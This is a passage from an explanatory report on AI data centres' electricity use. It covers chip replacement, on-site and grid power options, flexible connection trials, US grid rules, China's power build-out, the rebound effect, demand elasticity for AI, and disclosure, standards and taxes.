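The limit leaves enormous room for improvement, but it gives no reason to expect improvement soon. Chips use most of their energy charging wires, reading memory and switching transistors at voltages high enough to avoid errors. The limit applies only to erasing bits, and its formula doesn't show how to reduce these other uses. A computer could in principle avoid even the minimum energy for erasing bits by never erasing anything, but it would need a constant supply of blank memory. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi,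 2026) treats the limit as a conceptual reference point that current hardware is far from reaching.

### Making and replacing chips

Making a new chip takes energy, which offsets part of what it saves. Specialists disagree about how much this matters, though they usually discuss carbon emissions instead of energy. Dally said manufacturing accounts for only a small part of a GPU's lifetime emissions. Carole-Jean Wu of Meta expects manufacturing to account for most emissions from devices in future. Both could be right, because if a data centre switches to clean electricity, its operating emissions fall and manufacturing makes up a larger share of the total, even though the chips use as much energy as before.

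Replacing a chip could still save energy after counting the energy used to make the new one. A chip that draws 1,000 watts all year uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours. A new one that does the same work with 35% less energy saves about 3,070 kilowatt-hours a year. If manufacturing it took 3,000 kilowatt-hours, a number chosen only for illustration, the new chip would save more than that within a year. But total energy use goes up if the company also keeps the old chip running.

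Companies have little financial reason to scrap a working chip just to save electricity. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, an H100 drawing its full 700 watts uses about $490 of electricity a year, and the rest of the data centre might bring that to $1,200. A 35% saving would be worth around $430 a year, while the H100 cost $34,000 when it came out. But if a site can't get more power, replacing H100s with B200s would let it produce about 54% more tokens from the same supply, based on the median Chung and colleagues measured. Dally advised retiring old hardware to improve efficiency, though his company sells the replacements.

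Replacement also depends on the supply of new chips. According to Epoch AI, high-bandwidth memory was perhaps the tightest limit on chip production in late 2025. While chips are scarce, a company that replaces an old chip with a new one can't use the new one to expand.

Old chips stay in use for years. Dally said a new GPU generally takes one to two years to make an impact. Epoch AI found that developers kept training frontier models on a leading chip for a median of 3.9 years after its release.

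But rapid growth keeps the average chip fairly young. If sales of computing capacity keep growing about 2.5-fold a year and companies retire no chips, about 60% of capacity is less than a year old. With new chips becoming 40% more efficient each year, the average operation then takes about 57% more energy than on the newest chips, which puts average efficiency 16 months behind theirs. If sales stopped growing and companies replaced each chip after four years, the average operation would take about 2.1 times as much energy as on the newest chips, and average efficiency would be more than two years behind.

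Specialised chips could shorten these lifetimes. Google now makes separate chips for training and inference, and its designers had to predict years in advance what models would need. Sze warned that a specialised chip may not support new kinds of models, so companies might have to replace it sooner.

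## Supplying data centres with more electricity

More efficient chips let a site do more computing with the electricity it already has, but utilities and developers can also supply more electricity. People who prioritise supply argue that if customers and researchers value AI enough to pay for its electricity, power companies should build the plants and lines to provide it, as they do for factories and homes. Engineers already know how to build gas plants and solar farms, whereas the timing of the next efficiency gain is uncertain. More supply relieves a shortage and may cut emissions if clean plants replace dirtier ones, but it does not reduce the amount of electricity that data centres use.

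### The options compared

Most costs in the table are the investment bank Lazard's June 2025 estimates for new American plants without subsidies. The grid price is Ostrovsky's illustrative 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $80 per megawatt-hour (MWh). The emissions figures cover only generating electricity, not construction or gas leaks.

| Option | Time to first power | Cost | Scale | CO₂ (kg per MWh) | AI project |
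|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Under 1 year to 10 years | About $80 per MWh | Up to several GW | About 370, US average | OpenAI, Georgia: 3.2 GW, contracted |
| On-site gas turbines and engines | 4 months for small units, about 4 years for a large plant | $48–109 per MWh for a large plant, usually more for small units | Tens of MW to over 1 GW | 330–560 | xAI's Colossus, Memphis: operating |
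| Fuel cells | About 3 months | About $3,000 per kW, plus fuel | Tens to hundreds of MW | About 360 | Oracle with Bloom Energy: contracted |
| Solar with batteries | 1–2 years | $50–131 per MWh, with four-hour batteries | Limited mainly by land | 0 | Crusoe, Nevada: 12 MW, operating |
| Restarted nuclear | About 3 years | $1.6 billion for 835 MW | 600–850 MW per plant | 0 | Microsoft with Constellation, Pennsylvania: contracted |
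| New nuclear | 2030 or later | $141–220 per MWh | 50 MW to over 1 GW | 0 | Google with Kairos Power, Tennessee: 50 MW, contracted |
| Geothermal | 3–5 years | $66–109 per MWh | A few MW to hundreds of MW | Near 0 | Google with Fervo Energy, Nevada: 3.5 MW, operating |

A grid connection is usually the best option where the grid has spare capacity, because hundreds of power plants back each other up. Where the grid is full, getting connected can take many years. Some utilities have reported waits of seven to ten years to connect a large customer, and an average overhead transmission line takes more than ten years, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

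Developers often use gas generators while they wait for a grid connection. According to EPRI, xAI expected to draw 300 MW from the Memphis grid by autumn 2025 and relied partly on gas generators until then. A site that stays off the grid permanently also needs spare generators to keep running during repairs. For example, a site that draws 100 MW from 10 MW generators might install 12 or 13 of them instead of 10, which raises the cost of every megawatt-hour.

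Natural gas releases about 200 kilograms of carbon dioxide for each megawatt-hour of heat it contains, so emissions depend on how much of that energy a generator turns into electricity:

kg of CO₂ per MWh = 200 ÷ efficiency

A small gas turbine with an efficiency of 36% emits about 560 kg of CO2 per MWh of electricity, and a large modern gas plant at 60% emits about 330 kg. Fuel cells, which convert gas to electricity chemically instead of burning it, are about 55% efficient and emit around 360 kg. In July 2025, Bloom Energy expected to deliver fuel cells for a whole Oracle data centre within 90 days. The fuel cell cost in the table comes from a larger order in January 2026, when the utility AEP agreed to pay about $2.65 billion for up to 900 MW.

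Solar panels are quick to install, but Lazard's price does not include the cost of supplying power around the clock. If panels produce a quarter of their rated output on average, a data centre that draws 1 GW all the time needs 4 GW of panels. It also needs 14 GWh of batteries to get through 14 hours without useful sunlight, and more for a cloudy week. Developers therefore tend to keep a grid connection or gas generators as backup. Crusoe's site in Nevada, which opened in 2025 with old electric-car batteries, is tiny compared with a 1 GW data centre.

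Restarting a closed reactor is faster than building one because the plant and its power lines already exist. Mondaq's *“Large Loads”—Meaning Data Centers—Won’t Wait* (2026) summarises an article by the economists Jeff Makholm and Laura Olive, which uses Three Mile Island Unit 1 as a key example of how data centres get around the grid queue. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy the reactor's output for 20 years, and its owner, Constellation, planned to restart it in 2027. But very few closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart. The three American plants with restart projects would together provide about 2.2 GW, less than OpenAI's planned Georgia campus would draw.

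The most recent American expansion of a nuclear plant took nearly two decades. Kairos and other companies hope to build small reactors faster, but they have not yet done so with a commercial plant. Newer geothermal projects pump water through hot, dry rock deep underground, so developers could build in many more places than if they relied on natural hot springs. Fervo, a geothermal company, has yet to deliver most of the capacity it has promised.

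A company that needs power before 2028 can realistically choose from the grid, solar with batteries, gas generators and fuel cells. The last two run on natural gas, so the quickest supply often has high emissions. Contracts with existing clean plants do not solve this, because if a data centre buys the output of an existing reactor, other customers have to get their electricity elsewhere, perhaps from gas.

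Specialists disagree about how data centres' growing demand for electricity affects the climate overall. Matthew Zeitlin of the climate news site Heatmap reports that 34% of those who answered its survey thought AI was significantly slowing the move away from fossil fuels. Most of the founders and investors at climate start-ups, who have a financial interest in the answer, did not. One argued that growing demand gives new energy technologies buyers who will pay slightly more. Another investor agreed that data centres could have sped up the change in a different political environment, but thought that in the present one they were creating far more emissions.

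### Data centres in orbit

Solar panels in the right orbit get almost constant sunlight and need no land or grid connection. Google estimated in November 2025 that such panels could produce up to eight times as much electricity as the same panels on Earth. It calculated that launch prices would have to fall to about $200 per kilogram for the energy costs to be comparable to those on Earth, which it thought possible by the mid-2030s. It planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027.

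Cooling is also difficult, because a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. A surface at 60°C radiates about 0.6 kilowatts per square metre from each side, so a 1 GW data centre would need around 0.8 square kilometres of two-sided radiators, as well as several square kilometres of solar panels. Technicians also could not easily replace broken chips. Orbital data centres are therefore very unlikely to relieve a power shortage before 2030.

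### Connecting sooner by using less at peak hours

Utilities build the grid for the few hours a year when demand is highest, usually on very hot or cold days. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), found that average demand across 22 American grid areas was 53% of the peak. A data centre that cuts its use in the peak hours could therefore connect before the utility builds more power plants and lines.

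The Duke researchers took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in areas that make up 95% of the country's peak. They assumed that each area could supply as much as its highest past demand for the season. Then they added a constant new load and counted the energy it would have to give up to keep the total under that limit:

share curtailed = sum over all hours of (existing demand + new load − seasonal peak, where positive) ÷ (new load × 8,760)

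Suppose an area's record summer demand is 100 GW and new data centres there draw 5 GW. In an hour when everyone else uses 97 GW, the data centres have to cut 2 GW to keep total demand at 100 GW. They can run at full power whenever everyone else uses 95 GW or less.

| Share of the new load's yearly energy curtailed | New load the 22 areas could take | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
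|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

Losing 0.25% of a year's energy is equivalent to losing 22 hours of full operation, spread over 85 hours because most cuts are partial. At Abilene's capital cost, this would waste about $17 million a year for a one-gigawatt data centre, compared with $560 million for each month of waiting for power. A developer would gain from accepting these cuts even if doing so brought the connection forward by only a few weeks.

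The gigawatts in the table are less certain than this comparison suggests. Norris and colleagues left out limits on transmission lines and on how quickly power plants can start and stop, and they warn against treating the results as an accurate estimate of what the grid can take. But the study also left out the reserves that grid operators keep above the past peak, so it may understate how much generation is available.

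The study's totals for two regions are also smaller than the demand planned there. At 0.5% curtailment, it found room for 10 GW in Texas, where the top tier of ERCOT's queue alone is 66 GW. It found room for 17.8 GW on the grid that PJM operates in 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois and in Washington, D.C. PJM expects data centres to add 30 GW to its peak between 2024 and 2030, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). Flexibility could cover more than half of that growth, but PJM would still need new plants.

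### Trials of flexible data centres

Operators can cut the power a data centre draws from the grid by slowing its chips, pausing jobs, moving work to another region, or switching to batteries and on-site generators. Google has already reduced non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in Oregon, Nebraska, Europe and Taiwan. Newer trials test whether sites full of GPUs can do the same.

| Trial | Size | Result |
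|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, May 2025 | 256 GPUs | Cut power by 25% for three hours |
| London, five days | 96 GPUs, 130 kW | Cut power by 10–40% for two to ten hours, and by about 30% within 40 seconds in an emergency test |
| Virginia to Illinois | Two GPU clusters | Moved 10% of inference traffic during a winter peak |

In the Phoenix trial, Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues sorted jobs by how much delay their users could accept (*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, 2025). Some training jobs could lose up to half their speed over three to six hours, while answers to live users could not slow down. The software then chose which jobs to slow or pause. It met the utilities' targets and kept every job within its allowed delay in all 33 experiments.

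*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes the other two trials. In London, the electricity company National Grid and EPRI sent requests based on real events, including a power failure after a lightning strike in 2019 and the surge in demand when millions of football viewers put the kettle on. Some requests came with no warning, and the software did not know in advance when jobs would start or finish.

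These trials demonstrate the method well at a small scale, but a 1 GW campus is about 7,700 times the size of the London cluster, and none of them tested slowing a frontier training run. Many of the researchers also work for Emerald AI, which sells the software. The team decided which jobs could wait, and a commercial data centre full of urgent work would have fewer jobs it could pause.

Colangelo and colleagues, citing the Duke study, write that cuts of roughly 25% for up to 200 hours a year could make room for 100 GW of new load. That is close to the study's average at 0.5% curtailment, but the cuts vary a lot from hour to hour. The new load would have to cut its power use by more than a quarter in about 71 of the 177 hours, and by more than half in 22 of them. A site that can cut only 25% by slowing its chips would need batteries or generators for the deeper cuts.

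CNA's *Explainer-Data centers' 'flexible' power usage could save the grid billions* (2026) reports that respondents to an EPRI survey of data centres thought they could lower their peak use by 10 to 30%, and that most flexible-use projects so far have been pilots or one-off agreements. The largest is OpenAI's contract with Georgia Power, which makes 1 GW of the 3.2 GW at OpenAI's planned Effingham County campus flexible (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI introduces program to reduce AI data center energy demand*). In November 2026, OpenAI extended the idea to all the American campuses it develops itself, promising to reduce their electricity use in grid emergencies (Geman, 2026, *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts*). The promise does not cover data centres where it only rents capacity.

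Google, Nvidia and Emerald AI founded an industry group called the AI Energy Management Alliance in September 2026 to promote flexible data centres. Anthropic and several power companies joined them, according to Lilly (2026) in *NVIDIA And Google Want AI Data Centers To Give Power Back*. The alliance wants grid operators to judge a data centre by how fast, how long and how reliably it can cut its electricity use, regardless of the equipment involved. Tyler Norris, who led the Duke study, now works for Google and speaks for the alliance.

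### American rules for connecting large users

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates the transmission of electricity between states. State regulators set retail prices and approve new power plants. In June 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large users or propose better ones. It asked for faster studies, safeguards so that other customers don't pay for a data centre's upgrades, clearer rules for on-site generation, services for flexible users, and joint studies of data centres and the power plants that serve them.

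The law firm Linklaters (2026) points out that the orders do not apply to Texas or to utilities outside the six regions. They would therefore not cover OpenAI's campus in Georgia. All six operators had replied by the end of November. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares their proposals, none of which FERC had yet approved.

| Grid operator | Proposal for flexible or early connection | Proposal on who pays |
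|---|---|---|
| PJM (mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest) | Three new services for sites that can cut their use within five minutes | Left to separate filings by the owners of the lines |
| SPP (Great Plains) | Interruptible service for up to seven years while a site waits for upgrades | Region pays up to $500,000 per MW or $25 million, whichever is less; the site pays the rest |
| MISO (Midwest and parts of the South) | Flexible service tied to electricity prices | Standard contracts in which the site guarantees the cost of upgrades |
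| New York | Firm and interruptible service, and a service for sites that take no power from the grid | Contracts with financial security, and public summaries of upgrades |
| California | Temporary flexible connection | Local utilities keep the main role |
| New England | Sites that want guaranteed service must bring new power supply | Site pays for its upgrades, with a fee if it leaves |

Under SPP's limit, a company building a 1 GW site that needed $300 million of new lines would pay $275 million of the cost. It would have to guarantee that money even if it later cancelled the data centre. The guarantee protects other customers and discourages developers from applying for sites they may never build.

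PJM would study power plants and large users together in a single 12-month process, which it says should be twice as fast as the present one. However, it expects to take the first applications in late November 2027, so developers may not get results until the end of 2028. A flexible site that failed to cut its use when told to would lose service for 120 days, and a second failure would make the loss permanent. By the Abilene estimate, four idle months would cost a 1 GW site about $2.2 billion.

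Makholm and Olive doubt that the regional operators will solve the problem. They argue that the operators have an interest in the outcome and adapted badly when renewable developers wanted to connect, leaving a queue of projects with more capacity than all existing generation. They expect data centres to keep looking for ways to bypass the grid, including their own gas supply.

FERC has also limited what the operators can do. PJM wanted to cut off large new users first in a shortage unless they had arranged new generation to match their demand. FERC rejected most of that plan in October 2026 because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). Commissioner David Rosner agreed that data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, but said the states should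 make that rule, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. PJM expects to run short of power from 2027, before its faster connection process could begin.

### What data centres do to household bills

A new data centre can raise or lower other people's bills. Much of a bill pays for power lines and plants that cost the same however much electricity people use. Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh, so the price is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre buys another 2 TWh and the utility builds nothing, the price falls to 8.3 cents. But if the utility has to spend an extra $300 million a year on equipment, and all customers share the cost, the price rises to 10.8 cents.

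A data centre that pays for its own power line can still make electricity more expensive for everyone else. PJM holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in the hours of highest demand. When forecast demand for those hours rises faster than supply, the auction price goes up for every plant, including those built decades ago, and electricity suppliers pass the cost on to their customers. PJM's independent market monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centres, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A California Utility, Its Grid Operator and Google on AI Power Demand* (2026).

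These wholesale charges cover four years of supply. The data centres' part comes to about 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour if it is spread evenly over the roughly 800 TWh that PJM's customers use each year. A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $8 more. The actual increase varies by state and supplier, and the data centres pay some of the charges themselves.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, however, found that between 2019 and 2024 electricity prices tended to rise less in American states where demand grew faster, probably because more customers shared the fixed costs. Their data end before PJM's customers began paying the higher auction prices in June 2025. Both findings make sense if new demand lowers bills while the grid has spare capacity and raises them once it doesn't.

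Utilities can also build too much. In the 1970s a public power agency in Washington State began five nuclear plants because it expected demand to keep growing by 7% a year. Demand fell far short, the agency completed only one plant, and in 1983 it announced that it could not repay $2.25 billion in bonds. Some customers in the region still pay for the unfinished reactors. Households near a data centre that closes early or never opens could likewise end up paying for capacity built to supply it.

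"Take-or-pay" contracts move this risk to the developer, who pays for the promised power whether or not the site uses it. Since 2025, Ohio regulators have required new data centres served by AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they request, for up to 12 years. A company that requests 100 MW and uses 50 MW would pay for 85 MW. FERC's orders leave it to the states to protect households in this way, so people in neighbouring states may pay quite different amounts towards the cost of supplying similar data centres.

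### China's lead in building power plants

China is adding generating capacity about ten times as fast as the United States. Its National Energy Administration reported a capacity of about 3,890 GW at the end of 2025, about 540 GW more than a year earlier. American developers added 53 GW in 2025, according to the US Energy Information Administration.

Capacity is the most that plants can produce, and most of China's new plants depend on the weather. China added about 315 GW of solar panels in 2025. If they produce 14% of their rated output on average, which is typical for China, they supply about 44 GW, or 386 TWh a year. Wind farms and coal plants run for more of the year, so comparing countries by capacity alone can be misleading.

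Even so, China's electricity use rose by roughly 500 TWh in 2025, to about 10,400 TWh. That increase is slightly more than all the world's data centres used that year.

The IEA estimated that China's data centres used around 104 TWh in 2024, about a quarter of the world's data-centre consumption and a little over half the American total. This was only about 1% of China's electricity use, while factories, homes, air conditioning and electric vehicles accounted for most of the rest. Many of China's new solar and wind farms are in the north and west, far from the coastal cities, and the government has encouraged companies to build data centres closer to these farms.

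China could connect many more AI data centres than it has, but its companies have less access to the most advanced chips. They can partly make up for this by using more chips that are less efficient, which takes more electricity for the same work. Cheap and plentiful power makes that easier, but it can't replace chips they can't buy or make.

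## Whether these measures lower total energy use

More efficient models, chips and cooling reduce the energy each task takes, but people may respond by running more tasks, so total energy use can fall, stay the same or rise.

People who expect efficiency to hold down energy use can point to the 2010s. In *Data centers are more energy efficient than ever*, Hölzle, then Google's head of technical infrastructure, wrote that efficiency improvements had kept the energy use of the world's data centres almost flat while demand for cloud computing soared.

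Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, don't expect demand for AI to level off as it did for earlier services, which were limited by the time people have to watch videos or read social media. A reasoning model can give better answers the longer it computes, so a company can immediately use any saving for more computation. Even if hardware became 10 times more efficient and software 1,000 times, Wiesner and colleagues think companies would use the gains for deeper reasoning and wider deployment. They therefore want governments to limit demand directly, through caps or taxes.

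They also argue that efficiency gains are approaching physical limits. That is true of cooling in the best data centres, but chips still use millions of times the theoretical minimum energy. The case for limits depends much more on how demand responds to cheaper AI.

### How the rebound effect works

The rebound effect is the extra use that follows when efficiency makes something cheaper. The economist William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865, after better steam engines had made coal power cheaper and more widely used. He called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to expect economical use of fuel to reduce consumption, as *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) recounts. Economists express the effect as a percentage:

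rebound = (1 − actual saving ÷ expected saving) × 100%

A rebound of 100% means that extra use cancels the whole saving. Above 100%, total energy use rises, which is called backfire or the Jevons paradox. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) cites a simulation in which every industry became 5% more efficient. The rebound was 30% at first and 50% in the long run, so energy use was 3.5% lower at first and 2.5% lower in the long run. A similar study of Spain found a long-run rebound of 87%. Energy use still fell in both cases, but neither study was about AI.

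The size of the rebound depends on how much the price falls and how strongly demand responds. Economists measure that response as the price elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 1, a 1% price cut raises use by about 1%. If new values are written as fractions of the old ones:

total energy = energy per task × price^(−elasticity)

Suppose engineers halve the electricity an AI task takes, electricity makes up 10% of the task's price, and demand has an elasticity of 2. The price falls by only 5%, because the other 90% pays for chips, buildings and staff. Use rises by 11% (1 ÷ 0.95²). Total energy use falls by about 45% (0.5 × 1.11 ≈ 0.55).

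If the same gain also halves the computing the task needs, the company can serve twice as many customers with the same chips, so the whole price may halve. Use then quadruples, and total energy doubles.

| Elasticity of demand | Total energy if only electricity per task halves | Total energy if the whole price halves too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (use does not change) | −50% | −50% |
| 0.5 | −49% | −29% |
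| 1 | −47% | No change |
| 2 | −45% | +100% |

If the whole price of a task falls in proportion to the energy it uses, total energy use rises when the elasticity is above 1. If only the electricity bill falls, the elasticity in this example would have to exceed 13.5 for total energy use to rise, far above any estimate for AI. The assumption that electricity makes up 10% of the price is realistic, since it accounted for 6% to 14% of the yearly cost of the large projects compared earlier.

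Software improvements that reduce computation are much more likely than better cooling to increase total energy use, because they allow larger price cuts, which can increase demand. In July 2026 OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models cheaper to run and cut the prices of two of them, Luna by 80% and Terra by 20% (OpenAI, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026). A company could not cut a price by 80% by saving electricity alone.

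Power caps can have a negative rebound, meaning that total energy use falls by more than the saving per task. Capped chips run slower, so a company needs more of them to do the same work, which can raise prices and reduce use. If a cap saves 14% of the energy per task but makes each task take 7% longer, and electricity is 10% of the cost, the price of a task rises by about 5%. At a price elasticity of 2, use falls by 9% and total energy by 22%. But a company that has to charge more has little reason to adopt the cap voluntarily.

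New chips usually lower both the electricity and the hardware cost of a task, though not equally. In its model, for example, CSIS assumes that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 48% a year, while the power it needs falls only 28%. If a company spent the same amount on chips every year, each year's purchase would then draw about 38% more power than the last. Energy use could therefore rise even at an elasticity of 1.

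### A site that is short of power

Electrical and software savings have the same effect on total energy use where power limits output. Suppose a data centre always draws its maximum of 100 MW and needs 1 watt-hour per task. It completes 2.4 billion tasks a day. If engineers halve the energy per task and the company has enough chips and customers, the data centre completes 4.8 billion tasks a day and uses the same amount of electricity.

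Any saving has this effect at such a site, including better cooling, so the site's rebound is 100%.

Efficiency could still save energy by removing the need for a second 100 MW site, if customers want only 4.8 billion tasks a day. If they want 10 billion, the company will probably build the second site anyway, and the efficiency gain will save no electricity until demand is met.

### Why energy use stayed nearly flat from 2010 to 2018

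The main evidence that efficiency can offset growth comes from *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020), a study in the journal *Science* led by the energy researcher Eric Masanet. *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020) summarises the study's energy totals, and Data Center Knowledge, a trade publication, gives how much of that energy computing equipment used. The difference is the energy used for cooling and other overhead.

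| Data centres worldwide | 2010 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing done (2010 = 1) | 1 | 6.5 | +550% |
| Electricity for computing equipment | 92 TWh | 130 TWh | +41% |
| Electricity for cooling and other overhead | 102 TWh | 75 TWh | −26% |
| Total electricity | 194 TWh | 205 TWh | +6% |

The equipment's electricity use per unit of computing fell by 78%, with computing measured by the number of virtual machines. This measure is crude because one virtual machine can do much more work than another. Average PUE fell from about 2.1 to 1.6. If it had stayed at 2.1, total electricity use in 2018 would have been about 274 TWh.

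Much of the improvement came from moving work out of companies' own server rooms. In 2010, small traditional data centres ran 79% of the world's virtual machines, but by 2018 cloud companies ran 89% of them. A server that only one company uses wastes electricity if it is idle for most of the day, while a cloud company can use the same server for other customers' work. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) lists better cooling, power management, fuller use of servers, more efficient computing and lower idle power among the causes of the improvement.

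In the United States, data centres used about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016. The number of servers began to grow in 2017, and servers with GPUs for AI became common enough to raise total energy use. Consumption reached 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023, an average rise of 18% a year. Engineers kept making data centres more efficient, but companies added energy-intensive equipment faster. Smith and colleagues later revised the recent figures slightly downwards but still found that use rose to 192 TWh in 2024.

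Companies cannot repeat some of the earlier savings. They can move a workload from an underused server room to the cloud only once, and new AI sites have little cooling overhead left to cut.

The flat total also doesn't show how large the rebound was. If people would have wanted 6.5 times as much computing regardless of the energy it took, efficiency prevented a very large increase in energy use and the rebound was zero. If computing would have stayed at its 2010 level without the efficiency gains, energy use should have fallen by about 162 TWh. It rose by 11 TWh instead, a rebound of 107%. The actual rebound was probably between these extremes, since smartphones and streaming would have increased demand anyway, but cheaper computing made many services affordable.

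The rise since 2018 is just as ambiguous. Many people began using AI because models could do new things, and they might have done so even if computing had not become cheaper. To separate the two causes, researchers need to know how use changes when the price changes but the model stays the same.

### How demand for AI responds to price

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) came closest to that test. It used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can send requests to hundreds of models. Several companies often run the same open model at different prices, so the model's quality can't explain differences in their sales. The paper estimated, from 32,539 daily observations, how much more use a company attracted when its price was lower.

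The preferred estimates of elasticity were 1.08 and 1.11. The second has a wide margin of error, from roughly 0.7 to 1.5. If 1.11 were the elasticity for AI as a whole, halving both the price and the energy per task would raise total energy use by about 8%.

But Demirer and colleagues expect the market-wide figure to be much smaller. A developer who moves from an expensive provider to a cheap one adds to the cheap provider's sales without using more AI. OpenRouter also automatically sends some requests to cheaper providers. The researchers conclude that efficiency gains are unlikely to raise total energy use in the short run. They don't rule this out in the long run, because firms may take years to decide where to use AI, and total AI use has grown enormously as prices have fallen.

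OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that in 2026 a temporary discount, combined with OpenAI's own price cuts, made Terra 60% cheaper and Luna 90% cheaper for most of a 19-day period. Daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, which implies price elasticities of about 1.9 and 1.1.

Much of this growth also came from customers switching models, as about three-quarters of Terra and Luna's gain in market share came at the expense of other companies' models. Both had launched less than three weeks before the discount, so some growth was likely anyway. However, use of a third new model, Sol, rose by only 11% while its price stayed the same. Use of Terra and Luna was 38% higher in the six days after the temporary discount than during it, but OpenAI's permanent price cuts still applied. OpenRouter earns fees on what customers spend. Its post gives no figure for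 the effect on total demand or energy use.

Other evidence is mixed. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that demand responded little to price overall, but that people used very cheap models for far more tasks. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports an elasticity above 1 after a 50% price cut, but this result comes from a simulation and depends on its assumptions about how customers behave.

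These estimates also don't account for users switching to better models as efficiency improves. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years. Yet the average price customers paid per token barely changed during 2025, because they moved to more capable models. Price is only a rough guide to energy use, but this is strong evidence for Wiesner and colleagues' claim that users use efficiency gains to get better answers.

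Demand for AI may have a limit. In December 2025, about 90% of the tokens on OpenRouter came from models that scored 0.6 or less on an intelligence index, while the best available model scored over 0.7. Customers used much weaker models for translation than for programming. A better answer has to be worth its extra cost, and for many tasks a cheap model is already good enough.

An elasticity near 1 means that measures that cut the whole price of AI could save little or no energy in the short run. Over several years, as more firms adopt AI and users choose better models, energy use is more likely to rise than fall alongside these measures. Savings from measures that reduce only electricity use should mostly last at sites that have enough power.

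### Disclosure, labels and standards

According to *AI in the Era of Climate Change* in Communications of the ACM, Masanet said at a scientific meeting in 2025 that researchers lacked basic data on how many servers companies use, what kinds of data centre house them and how they are cooled. Mandatory disclosure would help utilities plan and let outsiders check companies' claims.

The European Union has two sets of disclosure rules that cover AI's energy use. The Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, requires annual reports from operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment. The reports cover total electricity use, the computing equipment's share of it, water use, renewable energy and reused heat. The European Commission publishes combined figures but keeps those for individual sites confidential. The directive also requires sites above 1 megawatt to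 reuse their waste heat unless they can show that this is not technically or economically feasible.

Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must record a model's known or estimated energy consumption and give that figure to regulators on request. That duty has applied to new models since August 2025. Neither law limits how much electricity a data centre or a model may use.

*Expert Assessment* (2025) warns that corporate sustainability reports often highlight efficiency gains while obscuring the growth in total consumption. For example, Google published the energy used by a median Gemini prompt, but not Gemini's total. Google has also acknowledged that AI's growing energy demand could make its emissions harder to reduce (*The environmental impact of ICT*, 2026). A disclosure rule aimed at total consumption would have to require companies to report totals, with separate figures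 for training and inference.

There is little evidence that disclosure alone makes data centres use less energy. Companies already know their electricity bills, and most customers choose models by price and quality. Publishing the figures could still embarrass a company with unusually high consumption, and governments need them before they can enforce a tax or cap.

Efficiency labels give customers the information in a simpler form. The EU began its data-centre reporting as the first step towards a common rating scheme. A label for a data centre is fairly easy to design, but one for a model is harder because the same model can use many times more energy on a science problem than on a chat reply. A label based on energy per token would make a model that writes long answers look more efficient than it is, so a fair test would have to measure the energy needed to complete a set of tasks at a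 required quality.

The rebound effect could also reduce or reverse any energy saving from model labels. Da Silva Barros and colleagues estimated that inference would use 27.8% less energy if everyone using an unnecessarily large model switched to an efficient one. If prices fell in proportion to energy use and demand had an elasticity of 0.5, the saving would shrink to about 15%. At an elasticity of 1.11, total energy use would rise by about 4%.

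Standards force the least efficient operators to improve, even if their customers ignore labels. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, as passed in 2023, required data centres that opened from July 2026 to reach a PUE of 1.2 within two years. A site that would otherwise have run at 1.5 saves 20% of its electricity, with little rebound because most of its costs stay the same. But such a standard doesn't limit the number of data centres. The average American AI site also already has a lower PUE than Germany's limit, so a standard like this would barely slow the growth of AI's electricity use.

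### Electricity prices and taxes

A tax on electricity raises the price of an AI task and rewards companies for saving energy. But if electricity makes up 10% of the task's price and demand has an elasticity of 1.11, doubling the electricity price would reduce AI use by only about 10%.

AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before. On the same assumptions, electricity would have to cost about 5.4 times as much for lower use to cancel one year's growth at that rate. Electricity would then make up more than a third of companies' costs, so they would also run chips more slowly, improve cooling and replace old equipment, and a lower tax might be enough. But the tax would have to be higher if demand across the whole market responds less to price than demand at a single provider does.

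A carbon tax makes electricity from gas and coal more expensive, so a company can avoid the tax by buying clean power and still use as much energy as before. That suits a government that wants to reduce emissions, but it does little to relieve a crowded grid. Charging more for electricity in peak hours would help the grid, though a company might respond by moving work to the night rather than using less energy.

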